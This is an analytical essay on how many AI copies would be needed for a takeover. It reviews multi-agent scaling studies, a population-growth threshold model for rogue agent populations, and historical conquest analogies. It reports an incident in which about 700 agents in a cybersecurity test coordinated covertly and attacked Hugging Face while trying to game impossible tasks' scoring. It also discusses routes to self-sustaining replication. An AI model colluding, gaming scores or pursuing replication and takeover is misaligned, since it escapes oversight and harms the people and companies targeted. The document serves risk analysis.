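A single agent passed 19.31% of the tests on average. Eight agents passed 20.68%, 32 passed 26.52% and 128 passed 28.78%. For pandoc, a program that converts documents, one agent passed 33.89% of the tests, 128 passed 50.94% and 1,024 passed 55.06%.

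*Ecology of AI Agents* describes these gains as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the group adds about the same number of percentage points. This is only approximate. On pandoc, each doubling added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents, but 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024. If the later rate continued, another ten points would take about 160,000 agents.

A staggered start may have handicapped the largest group. To keep agents from all claiming the same work, the researchers started one every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. The last of the 1,024 agents therefore began about an hour and three quarters in, and all agents had to stop adding features 45 minutes before the end.

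Percentage points are also a poor measure of useful work, because the remaining tests are presumably harder. On pandoc, larger groups reached the same score sooner. The group of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check. The group of 32 took 60 minutes and the group of eight took 90, while the single agent was still below 30% after two hours. With 16 times as many agents as the group of eight, the largest group took about a third of the time. For AIs that had to finish something before people noticed, speed could matter more than the final score.

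Zhan and colleagues also saw agents divide up the work in ways they had not been told to. In a group of 32, several agents approved a contribution, another found a case where it failed, and the group withdrew its approval until the contributor had fixed it. In a group of 128, agents chose reviewers for their experience. In a group of 1,024, several agents took on the job of combining other agents' code, and agents who knew the same technical area could take over when one of them failed. This is good evidence that a thousand copies can organise themselves without a leader, although they did so on a platform that researchers had built for the purpose, with a finished program to check their work against and nobody trying to stop them.

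They also used roughly a thousand times the computing power of one agent, and the argument from scarcity assumes hostile AIs will lack that much. Groups do worse when they have to share a fixed budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with groups that used the same total number of tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. Beyond three or four agents, each had too few tokens left for its own reasoning. Groups that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents needed 44 turns on average, about six times as many as one agent working alone. But 4,800 tokens is only a few pages of text, so the most useful group size is probably larger for a long project.

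Progress can also stall with plenty of budget left. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on a problem from a programming contest. They did no better than one agent on the fourth task, training a small language model, which is close to the experiment Trammell suggests. Most groups slowed down as their sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. In one test, 30 more proposals from every agent in a communicating team improved the result by only 1.4%. Teams that periodically discarded their sessions and started over did better, and on one task finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Some of what looks like a shared blind spot may therefore come from the agents' own accumulated notes, a problem that is easier to fix than a flaw in the model.

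### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a much larger group had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at the same time found such a flow about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

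The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on the problem, or 1.5 billion an hour. Based on GPT-5's performance on software tasks, that rate corresponds to 1,500 to 15,000 human-equivalents, although the conversion may be very different for a stronger model doing mathematics. The lowest guess at a takeover threshold, 5,000, falls within this range. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have done most of their thinking separately.

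We can't tell whether the proof needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI did not report what a smaller group would have done with the same model and time. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's staff then gave the solution of the related problem to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and switched to a better-trained version of the model during the project. The success casts some doubt on the claim in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that extra instances do not help with insight, but can't refute that claim without a smaller group for comparison.

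A chart in OpenAI's report shows the model solving more open problems as it uses more computing power. *Ecology of AI Agents* points out that OpenAI does not say whether the extra power went into more agents, longer thinking by each agent, or both.

People also did some of the coordinating, so they supplied part of what Trammell calls the parallelization technology. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, so that some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. They encouraged a variety of approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

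Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well. Thousands of agents can fail without harming the one that succeeds, and a computer can confirm which proof is right. In a takeover attempt, a failure might alert the defenders, and the copies couldn't check a plan in advance with anything like the certainty Lean provides for a proof. The result is strong evidence that thousands of copies can work together on a difficult problem, but it doesn't show how many would be enough to overcome people who resist.

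### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

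The figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not directly measure the share of copies that will go along with a hostile plan (the factor *h* in the commanded fraction), because agents came and went during those days. METR reports that by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part, so participation among agents in contact with each other was much higher than 58%. It was at most a few percent among all the agents that OpenAI launched. Most copies never took part in the conversation, so having similar dispositions did not make them all act together.

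Once agents could talk, they organised quickly. More than 50 had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. One agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began became a coordinator and assigned hundreds of others to different parts of a common project. It sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. It also noticed the problem Trammell describes and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents developed conventions for who owned a task and when others should stop.

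Some agents risked failing their own assignments by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because of such sacrifices. In this respect, adding agents brought a more than proportional gain. Human conspirators usually have to pay or persuade each other to take that kind of risk.

The agents' aim was modest compared with a takeover. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they tried to find a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the scoring worked. They did not need to keep anything afterwards or survive a response, and they ran throughout on computers that OpenAI controlled. Activity on the board dropped after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

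METR's counts are approximate because a small part of the activity is missing from its data and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The incident also doesn't let us compare group sizes, so we can't tell whether 70 agents would have managed what 700 did. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, according to *Ecology of AI Agents*, and more than 40 times as many joined the attack.

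## A threshold derived from a model of population growth

A group of 16 agents may fail at a task that 700 could manage, so safety tests on small groups can be a poor guide to large ones. Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka model this problem mathematically in *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026). Their model gives the number of misaligned agents above which the group would gain members faster than it lost them. Unlike the comparisons with armies and companies, this number follows from stated assumptions, so we can see what changes it.

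The idea comes from ecology. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species such benefits are so strong that a small population dies out where a large one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) had derived risk indicators for AI from ecological models a few months earlier.

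### Independent and collaborating agents

The population in the model consists of N units. A unit is a working AI system with its own tools, memory and budget, able to help add further units. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit, so N units may involve many more than N copies. Four quantities determine whether the population grows:

- p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N units to add more units succeeds.
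- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds for each existing unit.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of units that the population loses during the time one attempt takes, for example because people shut them down or their budgets run out.
- β (beta), the collaboration gain, measures how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group gets larger.

Suppose first that the units work alone, and that each has a probability q of success. In each interval N units can expect to add κqN units and lose μN, a net change of

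N × (κq − μ)

The size of the population doesn't affect the sign of this expression. If q is 0.1, κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, ten units gain one and lose two on average, while a million gain 100,000 and lose 200,000. Both populations shrink by a tenth. Independent agents therefore have no critical population size. Their population grows only if each agent is skilled enough for q to exceed μ/κ.

The forum essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* puts a similar condition in terms of money. Agents can survive, and therefore replicate, once they earn more than they spend. If an agent's earnings don't depend on how many other agents there are, this is the same as the independent case.

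Now suppose that all N units work on one attempt, and that success allows the population to add κN units. The expected change is then

N × (κp(N) − μ)

Because p(N) rises with N, a population can be too small to grow even though a larger population of identical agents would grow. The threshold is the population size at which the success rate reaches μ/κ, a value Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit.

To find the population at which this happens, they treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work, and they assume that each step solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. If each step tripled the work, for example, a β of 0.035 would mean that it solved just under 4% of the remaining cases. They also assume that N units do N times as much useful work as one. If a group of N_ref units succeeds with probability p_ref in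 a test, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 units. The largest group succeeds 10% of the time, but growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group lowers the chance of failure by 2.4% of its previous value, so 32 units fail 87.8% of the time instead of 90%. Growth requires a failure rate of 80%, which takes nearly five doublings:

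16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

The laboratory would see a population that could not sustain itself, yet a population of 500 units of the same model would grow. The threshold doesn't depend on the dramatic gains from adding agents that Naam doubts. In this example, raising the success rate from 10% to 20% takes 29 times as many agents.

Crawley and Tanaka chose these inputs for illustration. They call the model a toy theory and say that it does not establish whether current populations of agents are near a threshold.

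### How much the answer depends on β

The exponent in the formula is 1/β, or about 29 in the example, so small changes in the inputs produce very large changes in the result. Doubling β lowers the critical population to 86, and halving β raises it to 13,400.

The only public data Crawley and Tanaka could use to estimate β came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with one, four and 16 agents. One benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. The other, BrowseComp, tests difficult web searches. OpenAI ran both at five levels of reasoning effort, which gave five values of β for each benchmark. The table shows the formula's results for the lowest and highest values, with the other inputs the same as in the example.

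| Value of β | Where it comes from | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | Half the example's value | 13,400 |
| 0.025 | SEC-Bench Pro, lowest | 1,780 |
| 0.035 | The example | 463 |
| 0.069 | SEC-Bench Pro, highest | 88 |
| 0.113 | BrowseComp, lowest | 45 |
| 0.328 | BrowseComp, highest | 23 |

Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add units to a population. Each β is also estimated from only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against using the fitted curves to predict how larger groups would perform. The table therefore shows how uncertain the threshold is, but does not give a range that probably contains it.

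Better tests would help, but they would have to be very precise. If the laboratory moved from 16 units to 128, the model predicts a success rate of 16.3% with the example's β and 13.2% with half of it. These two values of β give thresholds of 463 and 13,400, so the tests would have to detect a difference of about three percentage points to tell them apart. Errors in p_ref also change the threshold. If the true success rate of 16 units were 12%, the threshold would be about 240, and if it were 8%, about 870. Even after 225 trials, a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of two points.

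Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes. They want developers to re-estimate the threshold for every new generation of models, because a more capable model may have a lower one. Given the precision required, a developer that followed this advice would probably need to keep the number of agents it deployed well below its best estimate of the threshold.

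### Whether more agents do more useful work

The threshold of 463 also depends on the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to the number of units. This assumption would fail if agents repeated each other's searches or shared an evaluator that could check only a limited number of results a day. Crawley and Tanaka calculate three alternatives with the other inputs unchanged.

In the first, useful work grows as N^0.72, so doubling the group raises its output by about 65%, and the critical population becomes 1,714. The exponent matches how the number of tokens grew with group size on BrowseComp. On SEC-Bench Pro the exponent was 0.54, which would give a critical population of about 8,100. Tokens are only a rough measure of useful work. If β is estimated directly from groups' success rates, adding this correction would count any wasted effort twice.

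In the second alternative, a bottleneck makes useful work level off once the group reaches a scale of about 1,500 units. The critical population is 550, not much higher than in the original example. But if β is below about 0.026, the success rate never reaches 20% and no population can grow. Halving β, which raised the threshold to 13,400 in the basic model, would prevent growth at any population size in this one.

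In the third case, coordination eventually takes so much effort that useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then declines. Only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow, and growth at any size requires β to be above about 0.033. Two of the five values from SEC-Bench Pro are below that. Crawley and Tanaka note that this case applies only if the congestion is unavoidable. If surplus agents could sit idle or form separate groups, useful work would level off instead of falling.

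Tanaka's own research group has found a task on which groups do worse beyond a certain size. In its Flag Game, each agent sees part of a national flag and trades guesses with the others about which country the flag belongs to. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents agree for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of turns. Groups of 16 did best, according to Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams of different models also did better than teams of a single model, which is a disadvantage for a population of identical copies.

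The Flag Game requires nearly everyone to agree, whereas a search can succeed as soon as one agent finds the answer and shares it. The game's optimum of 16 is therefore weak evidence about the search in Crawley and Tanaka's model. It may be more relevant to agents that must settle on a common plan.

### Losses and shared failures

Crawley and Tanaka assume that each unit is equally likely to be lost whatever the size of the population. They acknowledge that larger populations might be easier to detect, in which case μ would rise with N. Even a small rise could cancel the advantage of a larger population. Near the threshold in their example, doubling the population raises its success rate from 20% to about 22%. If the doubling also raised the fraction lost from 20% to 22%, the larger population would be no better off.

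*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) identifies another problem with assuming constant losses. Copies of one model may share weights, infrastructure and chips, so a single failure can hit many of them at once. The paper's evolutionary model therefore uses compounded long-run growth rather than average growth. A population that grows by 10% in each of nine intervals and loses 60% in the tenth has an average growth rate of 3% per interval, but it ends about 6% smaller than it began.

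The same distinction changes Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, because their units also succeed or fail together. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. A successful attempt multiplies the population by 1.8, and a failed one by 0.8. At the critical success rate of 20%, these average out to no change. But a typical run of five attempts has one success and four failures:

1.8 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.74

So the population typically shrinks by about a quarter, while a few lucky populations grow enough to keep the average unchanged. To avoid shrinking in a typical run, the agents would need to succeed 27.5% of the time, which raises the critical population from 463 to about 7,800. If gains and losses are ten times smaller, luck matters less and the critical population rises only to about 615. The formula uses only the ratio of μ to κ, so it gives 463 in both cases.

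Losses could also depend on population size if AIs need human help to recover from failures. Lo and Zhao point out that people do much of the work of restoring AI systems after a failure, and that a growing number of AIs may have to share a limited supply of this help. Hostile AIs that relied on it would find recovery harder as their numbers grew. AIs that could restore themselves would not have this limit.

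### What scarce chips do to the threshold

The basic model also holds κ constant, which means compute never runs short, but the argument from scarcity depends on compute running short. If chips are hard to obtain, each success adds fewer units, so κ is lower and the agents must succeed more often to replace their losses. The table varies κ and keeps μ and the example's other inputs fixed.

| κ compared with the example | Success rate needed for growth | Critical population |
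|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 10% | 16 |
| The same | 20% | 463 |
| 10% lower | 22% | 1,040 |
| 20% lower | 25% | 2,900 |
| Half | 40% | 1.7 million |
| One fifth | 100% | None |

In this model, a moderate shortage of chips can therefore greatly raise the critical population. Halving κ, the number of agents added per success, raises it by a factor of more than 3,000. Doubling μ would have the same effect, which defenders could achieve by removing agents twice as fast. These results depend on the small value of β. With β at 0.328, the highest value from BrowseComp, halving κ raises the critical population only from 23 to 55.

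A growing population could also create a shortage by using up the chips within its reach. Suppose μ is 0.2 and κ falls linearly from 1 towards zero as the population approaches the maximum the available chips can run. If that maximum is 100,000 units, populations below about 480 shrink, while larger ones grow to about 36,000, where additions only balance losses. If the maximum is 10,000 units, no population grows, because κ falls too quickly for the rising success rate to make up for it.

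These calculations apply to additions that need more chips. Crawley and Tanaka also count AI systems that are already running when they join the population, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. These systems already have chips, so a shortage of new chips would do little to stop them from joining.

### From growth to takeover

The critical population is a threshold for growth and may be far below N\*, the threshold population for takeover. A group of 500 agents that gains slightly more members than it loses is not yet a threat to humanity's control of the future. The critical population in the example, 463 units, is about a tenth of the lowest guess at a takeover threshold, 5,000 human-equivalents, although a unit is not the same as a human-equivalent.

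If growth is possible, however, keeping the initial number of hostile AIs below N\* is not enough. Scarcity must also keep them below the critical population, or leave so few chips within their reach that growth stops before they get to N\*. In the example with room for 100,000 units, a population of 500 would eventually pass a takeover threshold of 5,000 but never come close to one of 10 million.

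A takeover does not always require this kind of growth. Hostile AIs that already ran on most of a developer's chips might exceed N\* without adding any units. The critical population matters most when only a small group of AIs is out of control at the start.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), written by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes for METR, had found no decisive barrier to such a group growing into a self-sustaining population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents. This judgement concerns how far growth could go, whereas Crawley and Tanaka's formula concerns how large a population must be for growth to start.

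Whether the world has enough chips to run a million human-equivalents depends on how many chips each one needs. At Epoch AI's median of 0.07 H100-equivalents each, they would need 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.35% of the world's stock in May 2026. At 80 each, they would need 80 million, four times the world's stock, so METR's upper figure would have been out of reach.

Income could limit the population to fewer agents than the available chips could run. At the $5 to $9 an hour that 01.me calculated from token prices, an agent running continuously would cost $44,000 to $79,000 a year. A million of them would have to earn $44 billion to $79 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. But 01.me estimates the underlying cost at about $125 a month per agent, or $1.5 billion a year for a million. A population with its own machines could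 therefore grow much larger on the same income than one paying market prices.

Growth could also be slow. If κ is 0.1, μ is 0.02 and chips remain plentiful, a population of 1,000 needs roughly 1,000 attempts, one after another, to reach a million. That would take about six weeks if each attempt lasted an hour, and about 19 years if each lasted a week.

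## Whether skill matters more than numbers

The number of copies needed for a credible takeover threat depends on what each copy can do. Most of the thresholds so far assume copies about as capable as a human professional, and a more capable AI might need far fewer. If a thousand copies were already enough, growing to a million would matter less.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that ability matters more than numbers. His short essay "Superintelligence" (2009) traces humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Bostrom expected machines to think faster than people, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But he thought the "qualitative" advantages of better mental architecture and better ways of learning might matter even more. We can account for speed by multiplying the number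 of human-equivalents, but there is no obvious multiplier for having ideas that no human would have.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humans facing superintelligent AI to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. That would still be true if there were ten times as many gorillas.

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the sixth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom calls such an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with one superpower could use it to get others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, could build the social skills it lacked. On this account, a takeover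 could begin with very few copies.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring a large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

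The reading guide suggests that human power may also come less from individual intelligence than from the ability to pass on knowledge. A commenter there thought that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Another answered that early humans, unlike chimpanzees, had spread across the planet. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, numbers do matter, because accumulating it took a great many people. But AIs would not have to repeat the process, because they learn from what people have already written and, as Bostrom noted, each new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew.

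Opponents can also change the rules. Participants in the same discussion considered an AI that only traded shares but did so better than everyone else. One worried that it would gather a large part of the world's wealth. Another expected the world to close the stock markets before that happened.

### Whether capability or volume comes first

In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt the claim that an AI would need to grow into a whole civilisation before it could threaten ours, because AIs can be dramatically more capable than any human. Even if the claim were true, they think AIs would reach that scale quickly. They argue that the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that high speed and volume follow soon afterwards. For example, it was not many years before computers other than the most powerful could also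 recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that once there are AIs that could take over with a million instances, a million instances will soon be running.

One estimate, offered as evidence that large numbers of copies are easy to reach, is that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, shortly after its release. This is probably too low. Epoch AI's estimate for the following month is 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. To produce that many, each of 200,000 instances would have had to write 1,100 tokens a second. At a more typical 35 tokens a second, it would have taken about 6 million instances.

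Developers could already run millions of sessions of GPT-5, though no number of them could take over the world. If the first model that could do it with a million instances costs about as much to run as GPT-5 did, a million will be available on the day of its release, and scarcity will provide no protection. The scarcity argument holds only if that model is far more expensive per copy. Toby Ord's point about compute per task gives one reason why it might be, and the early years of speech recognition are a precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such periods of scarcity have tended to be short, but people who rely on scarcity claim only that there will be one.

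### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, looked for historical evidence that small forces can take over large states. In 2020 he described three conquests for AI Impacts and stressed that he was not a historian.

| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors by the final assault; smallpox during the campaign |
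| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Civil war and an epidemic; alliances with Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Allies gained from local conflicts; no epidemic |

Afonso wanted to hold strategic ports rather than conquer whole empires. The other two captured emperors and ruled through them for a time. All three had better technology than their opponents in some respects, but not overwhelmingly better, and all three faced rivals on their own side. Kokotajlo later said that, based on an inventory of the conquistadors' equipment, he would have expected them to defeat a force perhaps ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about 10,000 times their size.

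Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which came largely from experience. Pizarro's strategy resembled the one Cortés had used a decade before, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

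Most of the soldiers who won these wars were not European. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had at most one Spaniard for every 80 local warriors, and the defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 men, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. The conquest shows that a few hundred people can assemble a large army, but it doesn't show that they can beat one on their own. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as this kind of diplomatic process. A group persuades people to obey it by looking like the side others will choose, and by defeating rivals one at a time, with each victory bringing allies for the next.

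If AIs could gather human followers in the same way, N\* would include only the AIs and might be very small. Kokotajlo suggests thinking more of humans with AI advisers fighting other humans than of robots fighting humans. In that scenario, the advisers somehow become the real rulers by the end.

Readers objected that disease explains the American conquests better than skill does. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, mainly by creating chaos they could exploit. But smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fought his way out of the city. It also killed his allies, and he still faced a huge army in the final battle. Afonso won without an epidemic. Kokotajlo read several histories after writing the post and kept his conclusion. Even if disease was essential in the Americas, modern societies also have periods of disorder,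 though few as severe.

Another objection came from a commenter on the talk, who drew on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to point out that many of the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and sought allies of their own against the strongest local power. The Spanish then left most local power structures in place, worked through local elites, and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Direct control took much longer, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. So the conquests were easier than they look from the totals, because the Spanish needed to replace only the top of an existing empire. That makes them a better precedent for AIs that take over working institutions than for AIs that have to build their own.

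The three cases also leave out the people who made the soldiers' equipment. A participant in a discussion on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, noted that the Europeans arrived with cannons and other modern weapons, and would have needed decades to make them from scratch. A society of millions had produced the equipment that 500 men carried, and AIs would also need a source of equipment.

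It is also uncertain how often such attempts fail. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. One reader of the original post wondered why small, capable groups do not take over more countries today, and suggested, among other reasons, that leading nations might punish anyone who tried. The Aztecs had no outside power to help them, and humanity as a whole would not either, although its governments could help each other.

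### Physical work

Lee thinks that intelligence is less useful without people, materials and time. In reply to Karnofsky's essay, he imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and wanted to build an army able to defeat humanity. It would need large factories, which require permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Human workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. If the AI built on a remote island, it would first need to build ports and airports. Lee argued that a top-tier military takes so many resources and so long to build that governments would notice and stop the project. Adding more copies, or smarter ones, would do little to shorten most of these delays.

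Lee's readers replied that an AI would not need an army of its own. They pointed out that people already use money from remote jobs to hire others in cities they never visit, and that millions of people take directions from automated systems every day. Lee found some of the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how they would lead to control of the world. He agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he wanted to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AIs are likely to end up controlling important infrastructure without any hostile act. Lee and MIRI both consider it dangerous to hand over control, but they disagree about whether people will do it.

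Lee makes the fullest recent case for physical dependence in his Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra about when AIs could survive and multiply without any human labour. He argued that robots lack the touch and dexterity of a human hand, and that a machine which needs repair every week cannot replace a body that works for decades. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

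Cotra replied that chip companies have good reasons to train AIs on this knowledge, because it would let them build more factories. She added that sufficiently general AIs could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She suspects that robots are less useful than people today mostly because of the AI that controls them, not their hardware. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) had called a self-sufficient AI population plausible within five to ten years, and in the debate she thought it more likely than not within ten. Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years.

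Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people AIs would need before they became self-sufficient. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. The AI would instruct the workers through earpieces and watch through head-mounted cameras. Lee guessed tens of millions, because somebody has to be present at each mine, cable and crawl space where a robot gets stuck, but he later said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. At ten workers per copy, directing 30 million people would take 3 million copies. More skilled copies might each direct more workers, but the work would still require 30 million people.

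A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that the same dependence means an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because GPUs last only about five to seven years and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. The AI could avoid the risk by practising every step beforehand, but people could detect that much more easily than a hidden motive. A commenter objected that the post made no serious attempt to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious partial solutions. Even if the argument is right, it only gives AIs a reason to keep people alive, which they could do after taking control.

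*Silicon leash* extends the argument to seizing control. It claims that for at least a decade, any superintelligence will depend on willing experts to make its chips, since nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate. This is a stronger objection to takeover, although the conquest of Mexico counts somewhat against it. The Spanish kept tribute and labour flowing through local elites even while they did not speak the local languages. Running a modern chip factory takes more willing cooperation than collecting tribute, but its staff might keep working for a company without knowing who controlled it.

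People will also depend on AIs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI, yet find doing so too disruptive because finance, medicine or logistics would stop. Backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work would reduce the disruption. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about power grids and financial networks, and adds that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. This last claim assumes the ability that Lee disputes, but switching off a system that people rely on would be disruptive even with quite ordinary AI.

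The physical world also slows the supply of copies. An engineer at a Samsung chip plant estimates in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in chip output from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%, even if humanoid robots were available immediately. After three years, output would be about 30% higher instead of 23%. But AI chips are only part of that output. The world's stock of AI computing power grew by about a third between January and May 2026, so slow growth in overall chip output has not yet held it back much.

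Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that the material world, not a shortage of intelligence, limits economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that human labour has so far limited what machines can produce, but predicts that this will change. AIs could design robots and manage the people who build them, until the industrial base could expand without human labour. If so, the limit is temporary, and AIs willing to wait could let people build the robots that remove it.

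### From ten million copies to 100,000

Suppose that takeover requires 10 million copies when each does the work of one person. If each copy instead does the work of 100 people, simple division gives

10,000,000 / 100 = 100,000 copies

N\* is still 10 million human-equivalents, but fewer copies can now supply that much work. Whether this makes a takeover easier depends on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needs 100 times as much as before, the world can run only a hundredth as many, and the threshold is exactly as hard to reach. At Epoch AI's median of 0.07 H100-equivalents per worker, 10 million workers need 700,000 H100-equivalents. The 100,000 better copies would need only 7,000 if each used no more computing power than before, but the full 700,000 if computing power rose in line with ability.

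The division also assumes that skill can replace numbers everywhere. Some jobs need one copy's attention for as long as they last, such as talking to a person or watching over a machine. If such jobs make up a share *b* of the work, and a copy is q times as productive at everything else, the number of copies needed is

N\* × (b + (1 − b) / q)

With *q* at 100 and *b* at 1%, the answer is 199,000 copies, almost twice the simple estimate. With *b* at 10%, it is 1.09 million, and no amount of extra skill could bring the number below a million. The source of the skill also matters, because a copy that thinks 100 times as fast can hold many conversations at once by switching between them, while one that only has better judgement cannot. Neither kind of copy can, by itself, do work that needs human hands.

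But 100,000 could also be too high. A hundred ordinary strategists do not add up to one outstanding strategist, so copies with abilities that no human has might need much less than 10 million people's worth of work. A smaller group is also less likely to expose its plan. At the one-in-a-million risk per copy from the earlier example, 100,000 copies would have only about a 10% chance of exposing it.

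### Thresholds when people also have AIs

Like Karnofsky, Bostrom measures the strength of AIs relative to their opposition. He also describes a threshold for a patient, united agent with no rivals, and thinks human intelligence already exceeds it. On his view, other people, who will also have AIs, are much of what makes takeover difficult.

Kokotajlo argues that taking over doesn't require first being stronger than the rest of the world combined, because the conquistadors never were. He also treats skill as relative, arguing that an AI even slightly better than the others might still take over in a world full of weaker AIs that people mostly control.

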